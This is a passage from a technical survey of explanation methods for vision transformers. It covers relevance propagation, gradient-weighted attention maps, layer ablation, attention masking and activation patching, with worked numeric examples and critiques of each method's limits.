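The gradient measures how much the logit would change if attention increased slightly. In the zebra example, it is high for the mane, but at the class token's actual attention weight of 0.02, the mane contributes only a fifth as much to the logit as the flank. A patch can therefore be bright in a gradient map even though it contributed little to the logit.

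LeGrad is better at suppressing tokens that attract attention regardless of the class. Their gradients tend to be small, so they largely disappear from its map, whereas methods that multiply by the attention weight can still show them as bright spots on the background.

$s_\ell$ comes from applying the final classifier to intermediate tokens, so a weak map at an early layer doesn't show that class information is missing. The same is true of a low score in patch decoding.

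### Passing relevance through the attention step

AttnLRP aims to split the logit itself into shares, including negative ones. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $W_{ji}$ and outputs $z_j$, its basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. An input that contributes 4 to an output of 5 gets 80% of the output's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues found that this rule gave noisy maps in ViTs, so for these models they use a variant that favours positive contributions. GELU passes relevance on unchanged.

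The difficult part is the attention step, where the model multiplies attention weights by values and both depend on the image. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) had proposed treating the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then goes to the values:

$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,x_k}\,R(y_i)$$

AttnLRP instead gives half to the values and half to the attention weights. The second half then has to pass through the softmax. If $x_i$ is now the score of patch $i$ before the softmax and $A_i$ its attention weight, the rule is

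$$R(x_i) = x_i\left(R(A_i) - A_i\sum_j R(A_j)\right)$$

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), multiplying each score by its gradient gives the same rule.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) calls the version with constant weights CP-LRP. The two versions can disagree about whether a patch counts for or against a class. CP-LRP gives the sky in our example its contribution of +0.03. AttnLRP gives 0.015 to the sky's value and 0.015 to its attention weight. The four attention weights together have a relevance of 0.12, so if the sky's score before the softmax is 2, that score gets

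$$2 \times (0.015 - 0.6 \times 0.12) = -0.114$$

The score is a product of the class token's query and the sky's key, so half of this, −0.057, goes to the sky. The sky's total is −0.042. A negative share fits the earlier calculation, in which removing the sky raised the zebra logit. CP-LRP cannot show this effect because it does not account for why the class token attended to the sky.

However, the sign is unreliable because the rule depends on a constant that has no effect on the output. Subtracting 4 from all four scores would leave the attention weights and the prediction unchanged, but the sky's score would then be −2 and its total share +0.072.

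The softmax rule also passes on only part of the relevance. In the example, 0.12 goes in and −0.03 comes out. A bias term absorbs the difference, because a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues count the absorbed relevance as preserved, but it does not appear in the heatmap.

Another part of the total belongs to the position vectors, which reflect where a patch is, not what it shows. *Revisiting LRP* reports that earlier methods ignored this part and so broke conservation.

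In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended LRP to hierarchical models such as Swin. They treat patch merging as a linear layer applied to several tokens joined end to end, so the ordinary rule for linear layers applies, and they use the CP-LRP rule for attention. When they applied AttnLRP to such models without new rules, the total relevance sometimes fell to zero and sometimes grew several times over. These maps still located objects well, which is possible because a map that sums to zero can have its brightest point on the object.

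Good localisation therefore doesn't show that a map divides up the prediction correctly. Conservation doesn't either, because a rule that gave the whole logit to the top-left patch of every photograph would conserve relevance perfectly.

### Measuring what the tokens carry

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, measure the token content that rollout ignores. Their method, TokenTM, compares each token $e_j$ with its transformed version $\tilde{e}_j$, the vector that the attention weight multiplies. Each token gets the weight

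$$w_j = \frac{\lVert\tilde{e}_j\rVert}{\lVert e_j\rVert}\cdot\frac{\exp(\cos(e_j,\tilde{e}_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(e_k,\tilde{e}_k))}$$

The first factor measures the change in a token's length, and the second is larger for tokens that keep their direction. TokenTM multiplies each attention weight by $w_j$ and by its gradient, sets negative gradients to zero, and adds the identity matrix for the skip connection. Unlike rollout, it also includes the MLPs, treating each as an attention step in which every token attends only to itself. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, starting from the lengths of the input tokens, to produce the map.

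In the zebra example, the length factor reduces the sky's score to almost nothing but raises the trunk's. The gradient then removes the trunk's score because the gradient is negative there. The gradient already contains the value vector, since $\partial y/\partial A_{0j} = u_j \cdot g$, so it would have removed most of the sky's score even without the length factor. TokenTM therefore counts part of the token's content twice. This may be why the new weights changed the results only modestly, raising the overlap between map and object in ViT-B from 58.3% to 60.3%.

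The direction factor is harder to justify. An attention step that turns a token towards the zebra direction may matter a lot to the prediction, but TokenTM gives it a lower weight because the direction has changed. The factor also sums to 1 over all 197 tokens, so its average is about 0.005. Unless the other factors are very large, each attention step becomes small next to the skip connection, and paths with two or more attention steps contribute almost nothing to the product. The map is then close to a sum of separate layers, even though the method multiplies them.

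Walker, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow*, also argue that matrices of token-to-token weights cannot explain a ViT on their own. Their framework, InFlow, combines these matrices with the patch embeddings, the vectors that represent the patches. It has rules for three arrangements:

- Components in series, such as one layer after another.
- Diverging paths, where a token goes both into a step and around it through the skip connection.
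- Converging paths, where the skip connection and the step's output add up again.

Where two paths converge, rollout's equal weights don't account for the lengths of the two vectors. If the vectors point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, which no table of positive weights can represent.

### Evidence for and against a class

Most of these methods discard negative values, so in the zebra example the trunk simply disappears. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep them. Their method, BiCAM, multiplies attention weight, value and gradient, and adds up the results over heads and layers:

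$$M(j) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \alpha^h_{\ell,0j}\;\left(v^h_{\ell,j}\cdot g^h_\ell\right)$$

Here $g^h_\ell$ is the gradient of the class logit with respect to head $h$'s output for the class token. When $\alpha$ is the model's own attention weights, one layer of this sum is the last column of our table. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" had the opposite signs.

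A negative patch is one whose contribution lowers the logit according to the local gradient. Su and Luo caution that we cannot infer from this what the model would predict if the patch were absent. The sky example shows how much the gradient-based estimate can differ from the effect of removing the patch.

BiCAM also spreads the attention weights more evenly by dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 before the softmax. On one dataset, the overlap between map and object was 0.37 at this setting and 0.11 with the model's own weights. The smoother map outlines objects better, but its values are no longer the contributions the model computed.

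The researchers also used the ratio of positive to negative values to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. The ratio rose under all three attacks they tried. However, they measured the rise against the unaltered version of the same photograph, which someone checking a suspicious image would not normally have.

### Adding a class map to rollout

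Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, add class information to rollout from another heatmap. They first run Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks that weights the features of the patches by their average gradients. After rescaling, every patch has a score $d_j$ between 0 and 1, and the class token has a score of 1. The researchers then change the rollout matrix at every layer:

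$$T_{ij} = \frac{(A+I)_{ij}\,d_i\,d_j}{\sum_k (A+I)_{ik}\,d_i\,d_k}$$

Only the score of the token that supplies the information has any effect, although the idea was to favour connections where both tokens matter to the class. As Jo and colleagues acknowledge, $d_i$ appears in every term of the row and cancels out.

Their experiments suggest that nearly all the class information in the map comes from Grad-CAM. They measured class sensitivity by comparing a method's patch rankings for two classes, where 0 means the rankings are identical. In ViT-B, rollout scored 0, the new method 0.259 and Grad-CAM alone 0.262. Multiplying ordinary rollout by the Grad-CAM scores only at the end gave 0.252.

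The new method did change how the intermediate layers' maps looked. In this experiment, the correlation between intermediate maps and the final map rose from −0.13 to 0.87. Part of this increase comes from the method itself, which applies the same Grad-CAM scores, computed for the final prediction, at every layer. An object's appearance in an early layer's map therefore does not show that the model had identified it by that layer.

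A map that is more sensitive to the class is not always a better explanation. In ViT-T, the smallest model, the new maps differed much more between classes than rollout's did, but were slightly worse at identifying patches that affected the model's confidence.

### Building the map layer by layer

The methods so far mainly produce one final map. Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, designed theirs to show how the map forms. An attention step normally adds up the weighted values from all patches, which loses track of where each came from. Their method, DAAM, stores the terms before the model adds them. For each layer $\ell$ it computes

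$$L_\ell(j) = \sum_{d} \max(0, c_{\ell,d})\; A_{\ell,0j}\, v_{\ell,j,d}, \qquad M_\ell(j) = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} L_k(j)$$

where $d$ runs over the features of the value vector and $c_{\ell,d}$ measures how strongly feature $d$ raises the class score. The map $M_\ell$ shows everything accumulated up to layer $\ell$.

For a photograph of a spider, the first map from a 12-layer DeiT-small did not highlight the animal. The spider's back was visible by layer 6 and brightened faster from layer 7, and from layer 10 the bright area spread to the two hind legs. Liao and colleagues argue that such a sequence can identify the layer that contributes most.

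Subtracting the previous map from the current one gives the layer's contribution, $L_\ell$, but only before rescaling. If the software stretches every map to run from 0 to 1, a faint early map looks as strong as a late one, and the differences no longer measure contributions. One then has to reduce each layer's map to a single number, for example by adding up its patch values, and divide by the total over all layers.

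The choice of that number can decide which layer comes out on top. Suppose three layers contribute the following amounts to a logit:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the object | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| From the background | −5 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of the signed total | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Share of the positive values | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Object only, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

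Layer 11 has the largest share of the signed total but scores zero on the last measure.

For LeGrad, Bousselham and colleagues used a measure like the previous one. They averaged the gradient inside the outlined object at every layer, then rescaled the results so the highest layer was 1 and the lowest was 0. They compared three ViT-L/14 models trained with the same loss on different data. The last layer scored highest in two of them, and the second-to-last in the third. The rescaling hides how large these differences were. The plot would run from 0 to 1 even if all 24 layers had shares between 4.1% and 4.3%.

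DAAM's shares also miss some positive contributions, because the method drops every feature with a negative coefficient, even when the feature's value is negative too. For example, it leaves out a feature with a coefficient of −2 and a value of −3, which raises the class score by 6. Nishankar and colleagues point out that the accumulated map need not add up to the prediction.

DAAM also needs a class token. In CaiT-S24, the class token is present only in the last two layers, so DAAM can't show how the map forms in earlier layers. Even when every layer has a class token, DAAM places each contribution at the position of the patch token that supplied it and does not trace what that token had already collected from other patches.

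For methods that multiply layers, a share is not even well defined. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what two attention steps add to the skip connection, then

$$(I + B_2)(I + B_1) = I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2B_1$$

The last term depends on both layers, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. Researchers can instead leave layers out and see how the map changes. Chefer and colleagues found that a map from the last layer alone overlapped the object almost as much as a map from all 12 layers (59.9% against 62.0%). A map from a layer near the input scored 39.1%.

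With BiCAM, the last layer alone did much worse, with an overlap of 0.15, compared with 0.37 for the last eight layers and 0.28 for all 12. The two studies used different photographs and cut-offs, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they show that a layer's apparent importance can depend heavily on the method. It also depended on the test in the BiCAM experiment, where the last eight layers matched the outlined objects best, but all 12 did slightly better at identifying the patches whose removal changed the prediction.

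## Finding decisive layers by intervention

The heatmaps described so far come from unmodified runs of the model. Even the gradient-based ones only estimate how the class score would respond to a very small change. An intervention changes an internal value, runs the remaining layers and compares the new output with the original. This is the most direct way to test whether the model uses the information in a layer, although the result depends on what replaces the original value. Ablation removes a component or blanks it out, while activation patching replaces its values with those from a run on another image.

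### Removing whole layers

Skip connections make it easy to remove a layer. Add two switches, $s_\ell$ and $t_\ell$, to the formulas for layer $\ell$:

$$u_\ell^i = z_{\ell-1}^i + s_\ell\, a_\ell^i, \qquad z_\ell^i = u_\ell^i + t_\ell\,\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(u_\ell^i))$$

With both switches at 1, the layer works normally. Setting $s_\ell$ to 0 removes the attention step, and setting $t_\ell$ to 0 removes the MLP. With both at 0, every token passes through the layer unchanged.

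Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, removed layers from trained ViTs in this way without retraining them. Removing any single layer except the first reduced accuracy only slightly, much as Veit and colleagues had found for convolutional networks. They then removed several layers at random, always keeping the first, using 25 random selections for each number of layers. Accuracy fell gradually, and faster in smaller models. Models pretrained on larger datasets were also more sensitive to layer removal, perhaps because they use more of their layers.

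Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, chose the layers that change their tokens least. They ran 512 images through each model and scored every layer by

$$S_\ell = 1 - \operatorname{mean}\,\cos(z_{\ell-1}^i,\, z_\ell^i)$$

where the mean covers all tokens and images. They then removed the layers with the lowest scores. A ViT-Base with 80.3% accuracy on ImageNet lost 7 percentage points after one removal and fell to 3.3% after four. DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe, tolerated roughly twice as many removals before it collapsed. The largest DINOv2 model kept 98.4% of its accuracy with 10 of its 40 layers gone. How much a ViT depends on each layer is therefore partly a result of its training, and a finding about one model may not hold for another with the same design.

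The ViT-Base result also shows that a layer can matter even if it barely changes the tokens. One reason may be that the score averages over 197 tokens, so the class token accounts for only about 0.5% of it. A late layer that rewrites the class token but barely changes the patch tokens would look safe to remove by this score. Raghu and colleagues found that the class token of ViT-B/16 changes mostly in late layers.

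Removing a whole layer can do less damage than removing part of one. When Viespoli and Nanni removed 10 complete layers from DINOv2, it kept 98.4% of its accuracy, compared with 89.5% without 10 MLPs and 83.7% without 10 attention steps. This may be because an attention step and the MLP after it push a token in opposite directions, so removing both changes little, but removing one leaves the other's effect uncorrected. The comparison doesn't prove this, because each strategy ranked its own components and so removed them at different depths. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who chose what to remove at random, instead found that removing parts of layers did less harm than removing whole ones.

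A drop in accuracy after ablation doesn't always mean that information is gone. Viespoli and Nanni also trained a new linear classifier on the shortened models, leaving all other weights fixed, and tested it on 12 other datasets. With the new classifier, ViT-Base tolerated moderate removals that had severely reduced its accuracy before. DINOv2 kept a median of 98.0% of its accuracy after losing 40 of its 80 attention steps and MLPs. The datasets differ from ImageNet, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that part of the original damage came from tokens reaching the old classifier in a form it could not use.

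A layer can contribute to a prediction even if removing it causes only a small drop in performance. Suppose the zebra logit leads the horse logit by 4, and two layers each contribute 3 to that lead. Removing either layer reduces the lead to 1, so the model still predicts zebra, but removing both puts the horse ahead by 2. Tests that remove one layer at a time and record only the predicted class would miss both contributions. Recording the logits would reveal them in this example, but not if one layer compensates for the loss of the other.

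### Blocking attention links

Removing an attention step cuts all of its links between tokens. A narrower test sets selected attention weights to zero, and the softmax then divides the full weight among the remaining tokens.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues let image patches attend only to patches within a certain horizontal and vertical distance. They applied this limit only at test time and kept all links to and from the class token. Accuracy declined gradually as they shortened the distance. It declined much more when they instead blocked the same number of links at random, except in a large ViT trained only on ImageNet.

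*Probing Information Flow in Vision Transformers Through Controlled Attention Perturbation* (2026) provides evidence that local links are important. One of its masks used a "small-world" pattern, which combines links between neighbouring patches with some random long-range links. The other masks concentrated the links on a few well-connected tokens. When the researchers tested the two parts of the small-world pattern separately, local links outperformed random links by a factor of 7.6.

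The effect of sparse attention also depended on the task. At 75% sparsity, performance fell by 2% for matching images with captions in CLIP, by 7% for classification, and by 274% for generating images with a diffusion model. The proposed explanation is that the diffusion model generates images in 250 steps, and errors carry over from one step to the next. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure for generation must come from a measure without that limit and is not directly comparable with the other two.

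Information can still travel between distant patches when every patch attends only to its immediate neighbours, so these results don't show that a classifier can do without information from distant parts of the image. Information can move one row or column per layer, so over 12 layers it can cross almost the entire 14 by 14 grid. In the experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, it could also travel through the class token, which takes only two layers. Local links may have performed better because models need direct exchange between neighbours more than between distant patches.

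Masks can also test at which depth the exchange of information between patches matters. In a ViT-B/16 pretrained on JFT-300M, Bhojanapalli and colleagues blocked all attention between different image patches but left attention to and from the class token in place. Doing this in the last few layers had relatively little effect on accuracy, while doing it in the first few caused a large drop. The architecture guarantees the small effect in the last layer, but the small effect in the layers just before it is a finding about the trained model and is consistent with the norm ratios that Raghu and colleagues measured.

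Masking may overstate how much a task needs these links, because the model was trained with all of them in place. Murphy's small ViT, which was trained entirely without attention and so could adapt to its absence, lost only 9 percentage points.

### How activation patching works

Ablation can push a model into a state that no photograph would produce. Activation patching reduces this problem by copying activations from the model's run on a source image $x_s$ into its run on a target image $x_t$. Ideally, the two images differ in only one respect, such as the presence of one object. Researchers often call the intact image "clean" and the altered one "corrupted", and either can be the source.

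1. Run both images through the model and store all tokens after every layer.
2. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a set of tokens $S$. In the target's run, replace those tokens with the source's:

$$\tilde z_\ell^i = \begin{cases} z_\ell^i(x_s) & \text{if } i \in S \\ z_\ell^i(x_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

3. Run the remaining layers on this mixture and record the output.

Let $m$ be the output of interest, for example the difference between two logits. A normalised effect is

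$$E_\ell(S) = \frac{\tilde m - m(x_t)}{m(x_s) - m(x_t)}$$

where $\tilde m$ is the output after the replacement. The effect is 0 if the output stays the same and 1 if it becomes the source's output. It can also be negative or greater than 1. If the logit difference is −4 for the target, 6 for the source and 1 after the replacement, the effect is 5/10, or 0.5.

Repeating the procedure for every token and layer gives a heatmap. For ViT-B/16 this takes 12 × 197 = 2,364 partial runs for each pair of images, so researchers often copy groups of tokens together, such as all those on an object.

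The architecture determines the results at both ends of this heatmap. Before layer 1, tokens differ only where the images differ, so copying all of the differing tokens there reproduces the source's answer exactly, and copying the class token changes nothing. After the last layer, copying the class token always reproduces the source's answer, and copying patch tokens has no effect. The influence must therefore move from the altered image patches to the class token somewhere in between. The experiment can show at which layers this happens and which other tokens are involved.

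### The counting experiment

Huang and Chang used activation patching to study how a ViT counts. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet, using three quarters of a set of 1,000 artificial images that had 100 images for each count from 1 to 10. The objects were black squares that filled one image patch and black rectangles that filled three. The model reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

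In the main example, one image contains a square, A, and a rectangle, B, and the other contains only A. The model correctly answers 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. Huang and Chang copied tokens between the two runs in both directions, one layer at a time, and tracked the difference between the logits for 2 and 1.

| Tokens copied | Do the images differ there? | Layers where the answer switches to the source's |
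|---|---|---|
| At B's position | Yes | Early |
| At A's position | No | Middle |
| Class token | No | Last |

The result for B is unsurprising, since tokens in early layers still mostly represent their own squares of the image. The result for A is more informative because A looks the same in both images, so its token can differ only through information from other tokens. Copying A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changes the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changes the answer from 2 to 1. Information about B had therefore reached A's token, and the model used it there. This is direct evidence for the kind of indirect route that attention rollout is meant to estimate. A heatmap based on these layers would therefore show part of B's influence at A's position.

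Linear probes gave almost the opposite result. They could barely decode the count from object tokens in the middle layers, where copying those tokens changed the answer, but decoded it with over 90% accuracy in the final layers, where copying them did not. From the class token, they decoded the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, well before copying that token had any effect.

Results on images with more objects show that the middle-layer tokens carry only part of the count. In the table, layers are numbered from 1 to 12.

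| Source image | Target image | Objects copied | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle and 2 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2, in layers 8–9 |
| Rectangle and 2 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and 1 square | 2 at most |
| Rectangle and 2 squares | 2 squares | Both squares | 3, in layers 7–10 |
| Rectangle and 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2, in layers 7–9 |
| Rectangle and 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and 1 square | 3 in layers 7–8, 2 in layer 9 |
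| Rectangle and 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and 2 squares | Never 4 |

The copied tokens push the answer towards the source's count but usually don't reach it. This suggests why object tokens can change the answer even when a probe reads the count from them poorly. The probe has to pick the exact count from ten options, while changing the answer from 1 to 2 may only require a sign that there is more than one object. The probes may also have missed information in the tokens, because they were trained on only about 750 images and each token has 768 numbers.

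The opposite mismatch, in which a probe predicts the count well but copying the token has no effect, is harder to dismiss. In the four-object example, copying the rectangle had no effect from layer 10 on, although at least two attention steps remained in which the model could have used the information. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in all 20 image pairs they tested.

### When replacing a cue's own tokens stops working

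When classifying photographs, a model may rely on a cue such as the background. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) looked for the last layer at which replacing the tokens at the cue's original position can still undo its effect. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model can classify most of them correctly from the background alone.

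Here the cue $q$ is the entire background. For each image $x$, Wang and Lu made a reference image $x^{\setminus q}$ with the same bird on a background of the opposite type. They kept only pairs in which the new background lowered the logit $z_c$ of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the background tokens from the reference run into the original run. A token counted as background if background covered at least a quarter of its image patch. They never replaced the class token.

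*Withdrawability* is the share of the background's effect that the replacement removes:

$$W_\ell = \frac{z_c(x) - \tilde z_{c,\ell}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

where $\tilde z_{c,\ell}$ is the logit after the replacement at layer $\ell$. Suppose the logit is 9 for the original image and 5 for the reference. If replacing the tokens at layer 3 lowers it to 5.4, withdrawability is 0.9. If the same replacement at layer 9 lowers it only to 8.6, withdrawability is 0.1.

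*Locality* measures how much of the difference between the two runs is still at the cue's position:

$$L_\ell = \frac{\sum_{i \in q} \lVert z_\ell^i(x) - z_\ell^i(x^{\setminus q}) \rVert}{\sum_{i} \lVert z_\ell^i(x) - z_\ell^i(x^{\setminus q}) \rVert}$$

The denominator sums over all tokens, including the class token. A low value means the change has spread to other tokens, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model uses it there.

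Wang and Lu call the loss of control "lock-in". It begins at the first layer where withdrawability falls to 0.20 or below and remains there for three layers in a row. In ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, 93.1% of the pairs reached lock-in. The median lock-in point was at 0.57 of the depth, or around layer 7 of 12, with an interquartile range of 0.50 to 0.65.

This depth varies from image to image, so the median is not a fixed property of the model. Lock-in began at half the depth or earlier for a quarter of the images that had it, and at about layer 8 or later for another quarter. The remaining 6.9% of pairs had no stable lock-in. The depth also depends on the cue. On UrbanCars, where the cues are the background and an object near the car, the median for the same architecture was 0.62, with an interquartile range of 0.54 to 0.71.

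A practical test supports choosing the layer separately for each image. Wang and Lu trained a small module that replaces the background tokens without needing a reference image. They measured accuracy on Waterbirds for the combination of bird type and background that the classifier handled worst. Average accuracy across ViT-B/16 and a convolutional network was 93.8% when the method chose a layer for each image, and 91.4% with the best single layer for all images. We would expect little or no gain if every image had the same lock-in depth.

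Several features of the method limit what the lock-in depth means:

- Some loss of control is inevitable, since withdrawability must be 0 after layer 12. The finding is how early it drops. Because the definition requires three low layers in a row, it also can't register a drop that begins after layer 10.
- The reference image contains the opposite shortcut. Replacing a water background with land removes evidence for a waterbird and adds evidence for a landbird, so withdrawability measures the two together.
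- Lock-in applies only to the background's own tokens. The class token or the bird's tokens may still offer a way to remove the effect, as Wang and Lu acknowledge.

They also report that locality declined before withdrawability in 88.5% of the pairs where both declined. They counted locality as having declined only if it fell to half its starting value, which is demanding when the cue is a background. If a bird covers 20% of the image, there are about 157 background tokens and 40 others, including the class token. For locality to fall from 1 to 0.5, the average difference at the other tokens has to be almost four times as large as at the background tokens. The 88.5% excludes every pair that never met this condition.

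Control experiments make it less likely that the trajectories come from image editing alone. Neither replacing the background with another of the same type nor replacing random tokens elsewhere produced the same pattern. But the random regions had to be as large as the cue without overlapping it, so the random-token control can't be run when the background fills more than half of the image. Enlarging the replaced region beyond the cue delayed lock-in but did not eliminate it, so the exact depth of lock-in depends partly on where one draws the cue's border.

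### Changing one direction and following it

Replacing a whole token changes all the information it contains. *From Edges to Depth* reports a more selective experiment on ViT-B/16, which changed only the tokens' information about how far objects are from the camera.

The study first used linear probes to find where spatial information was readable. Probes for object edges were most accurate at layer 5. Probes for distance had their lowest average error, 0.88 metres, at layer 8, compared with 1.12 metres for a ViT with random weights. The study concludes that the model computes edges first and distance two to three layers later. The evidence for that delay is weak, because the distance error at layer 5 was within a millimetre of the error at layer 8.

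A probe for distance reads each token along one direction in its 768-dimensional space. Let $\hat w_\ell$ be that direction at layer $\ell$, scaled to length 1. For 20 pairs of photographs with very different distances, the experiment changed a token $h$ of one photograph to match the corresponding token $h'$ of the other along that direction only:

$$\tilde h = h - (h \cdot \hat w_\ell)\,\hat w_\ell + (h' \cdot \hat w_\ell)\,\hat w_\ell$$

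The probes at later layers then measured how much of the change remained. A value of 1 means that the distance estimate had moved all the way to the other photograph's estimate.

| Layer changed | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
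| 11 | 0.483 | – | – | 0.483 |

The change at layer 8 lasted longer than those at layers 1 and 5, but less than a fifth of it remained by layer 12. The study attributes this fading to later layers partly recomputing the distance from the other 767 directions, which still encode the original photograph.

The change could also appear to fade because each layer has its own probe, and the probes may read different directions. The skip connection could carry the change forward intact, and the next probe would still register less of it. If the directions at layers 8 and 9 were 40 degrees apart, a layer 9 probe of equal strength would register only about 77% of a change made along layer 8's direction, even if nothing had overwritten it. The fading therefore shows that a change along one layer's direction doesn't lastingly alter later probes' distance readings, but it doesn't establish how much the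 model recomputes.

The experiment also measured the effect on the probes, not on the predicted class. According to the study, the result shows that the direction matters for reading distance information from the tokens, but not that the model uses distance to classify.

### From activation patching to an image heatmap

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, turn activation patching into a method for producing heatmaps of the image. Their method, CAAP, tests how well a small group of tokens supports a class when almost everything else in the model's input is blank:

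1. Run the photograph and a plain white image through the model and store the tokens from every layer.
2. Choose an image patch. Take the tokens of that patch and its eight neighbours from the photograph's run, and all other patch tokens from the white image's run. Do this in every layer up to a cut-off.
3. Let the class token collect information from this mixture, layer by layer. Beyond the cut-off, the nine tokens from the photograph also pass through the remaining layers.
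4. Use the model's score for the chosen class as the value of the central patch.

Writing $\mathcal{N}(j)$ for patch $j$ and its neighbours, the tokens in layers $\ell = 1, \dots, \lceil 2L/3 \rceil$ are

$$\tilde z_\ell^i = \begin{cases} z_\ell^i(x) & \text{if } i \in \mathcal{N}(j) \\ z_\ell^i(x_{\text{white}}) & \text{for all other patches} \end{cases}$$

and the heatmap's value at $j$ is the resulting class score. A separate run for every patch would be slow, so Izadi and colleagues give each patch its own copy of the class token and prevent the copies from attending to one another. One run can then compute the whole heatmap, after the initial runs that store the tokens.

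Tokens from the photograph's run have already exchanged information with the rest of the scene, so the token for a zebra's leg can contain information about the rest of the animal. Pasting nine squares of the photograph onto a white image would lose the information from outside those squares.

The same exchange is the reason for stopping two thirds of the way up, at layer 8 of 12 or layer 16 of 24. For a token $i$ on an object $O$, one can split what an attention head collects into two parts:

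$$\sum_{j \in O} A_{ij}v_j + \sum_{j \notin O} A_{ij}v_j$$

Izadi and colleagues found that, in the early layers of a 24-layer CLIP model, object tokens increasingly attended to other parts of the same object. The gap between this attention and attention to other areas was largest around the middle layers. In later layers, object tokens attended more to the background. Copying tokens from too few layers would therefore leave out much of what identifies the object, while continuing into the last layers would include information from elsewhere in the image and display it at the wrong position.

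They also tried every cut-off directly, measuring how far the class score fell when they removed the highlighted patches and how quickly it rose when they revealed them. Middle layers gave the best results, though results on the second test changed little over a wide range of cut-offs. Two thirds is a compromise that works well across models, not the point where mixing begins. In Huang and Chang's experiment, object A's token already carried usable information about object B by the middle layers, so mixing can matter earlier. In a similar case, CAAP could credit A for evidence that came from B.

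The 3 by 3 neighbourhood also limits the detail in the map. Two patches side by side share six of their nine copied tokens, so their scores will tend to be similar even if only one patch matters. A smooth bright area on a CAAP map is partly a result of this overlap. Copying single tokens would avoid the overlap, but it worked worst in Izadi and colleagues' tests, probably because one token among nearly 200 blank ones has too little influence.

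Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of photograph and blank tokens is unusual, even though each token comes from a real run. Their results changed little when they replaced the white image with a black one, a uniform average colour or noise, which makes it less likely that the maps depend on the choice of blank image. But a high score means only that a small region can support the class in an almost empty scene. The full photograph may contain enough other evidence that removing the region would not change the answer.

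## Finding paths between neurons, attention heads and features

CAAP maps and attention rollout describe information by its position in the image. They can suggest that the content of one image patch reached the class token through another patch, but not which attention head moved it or which MLP turned stripes into evidence for a zebra. To find these components, researchers trace paths between smaller parts of the network: single neurons, attention heads and MLPs, or features. Features are patterns in a token's values that represent something recognisable, such as a colour or a wheel.

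### Chains of single neurons

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* looks for one influential neuron in every layer. A neuron here is one of the values inside an MLP, of which ViT-B has 3,072 per layer. The method scores neurons jointly, because some may matter together even if none stands out alone. It sets the chosen neurons to zero, raises them together to their normal values $\bar w_n$ in 20 steps, and adds up the gradients of the correct class's probability $p$ along the way:

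$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n} \bar w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{\ell} \frac{\partial p(\alpha \bar w_1, \dots, \alpha \bar w_N)}{\partial w_\ell}\, d\alpha$$

The formula adapts integrated gradients, a standard technique that multiplies each neuron's value by its own gradient only. The products add up to the change in $p$ as the neurons go from zero to their normal values. The joint score instead multiplies each value by the sum of the gradients of all the chosen neurons. If two neurons have values of 1 and 3 and constant gradients of 0.10 and 0.02, switching them on raises $p$ by 1 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.16, but their joint score is (1 + 3) × (0.10 + 0.02) = 0.48. The score reported for ViT-L/32 is 1.0086, although a probability can't rise by more than 1. The joint score can be used to rank sets of neurons, but it doesn't measure how much they change $p$.

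ViT-B has about $10^{42}$ possible chains with one neuron per layer, far too many to compare. The search therefore picks the best neuron in layer 1, then the neuron in layer 2 that gives the highest joint score with it, and so on. This takes 36,864 comparisons but can miss the best chain because it never revises an earlier choice.

To test the chains, the researchers set the values of all neurons in a chain to zero, or doubled them, and measured the change in accuracy. They compared the results with those for chains of the most active neurons and chains found by Influence Pattern, an earlier gradient-based method.

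| Model | Most active neurons set to zero | Influence Pattern set to zero | Neuron path set to zero | Neuron path doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07% | −0.50% | −2.40% | +2.04% |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15% | −1.24% | −3.81% | +3.06% |
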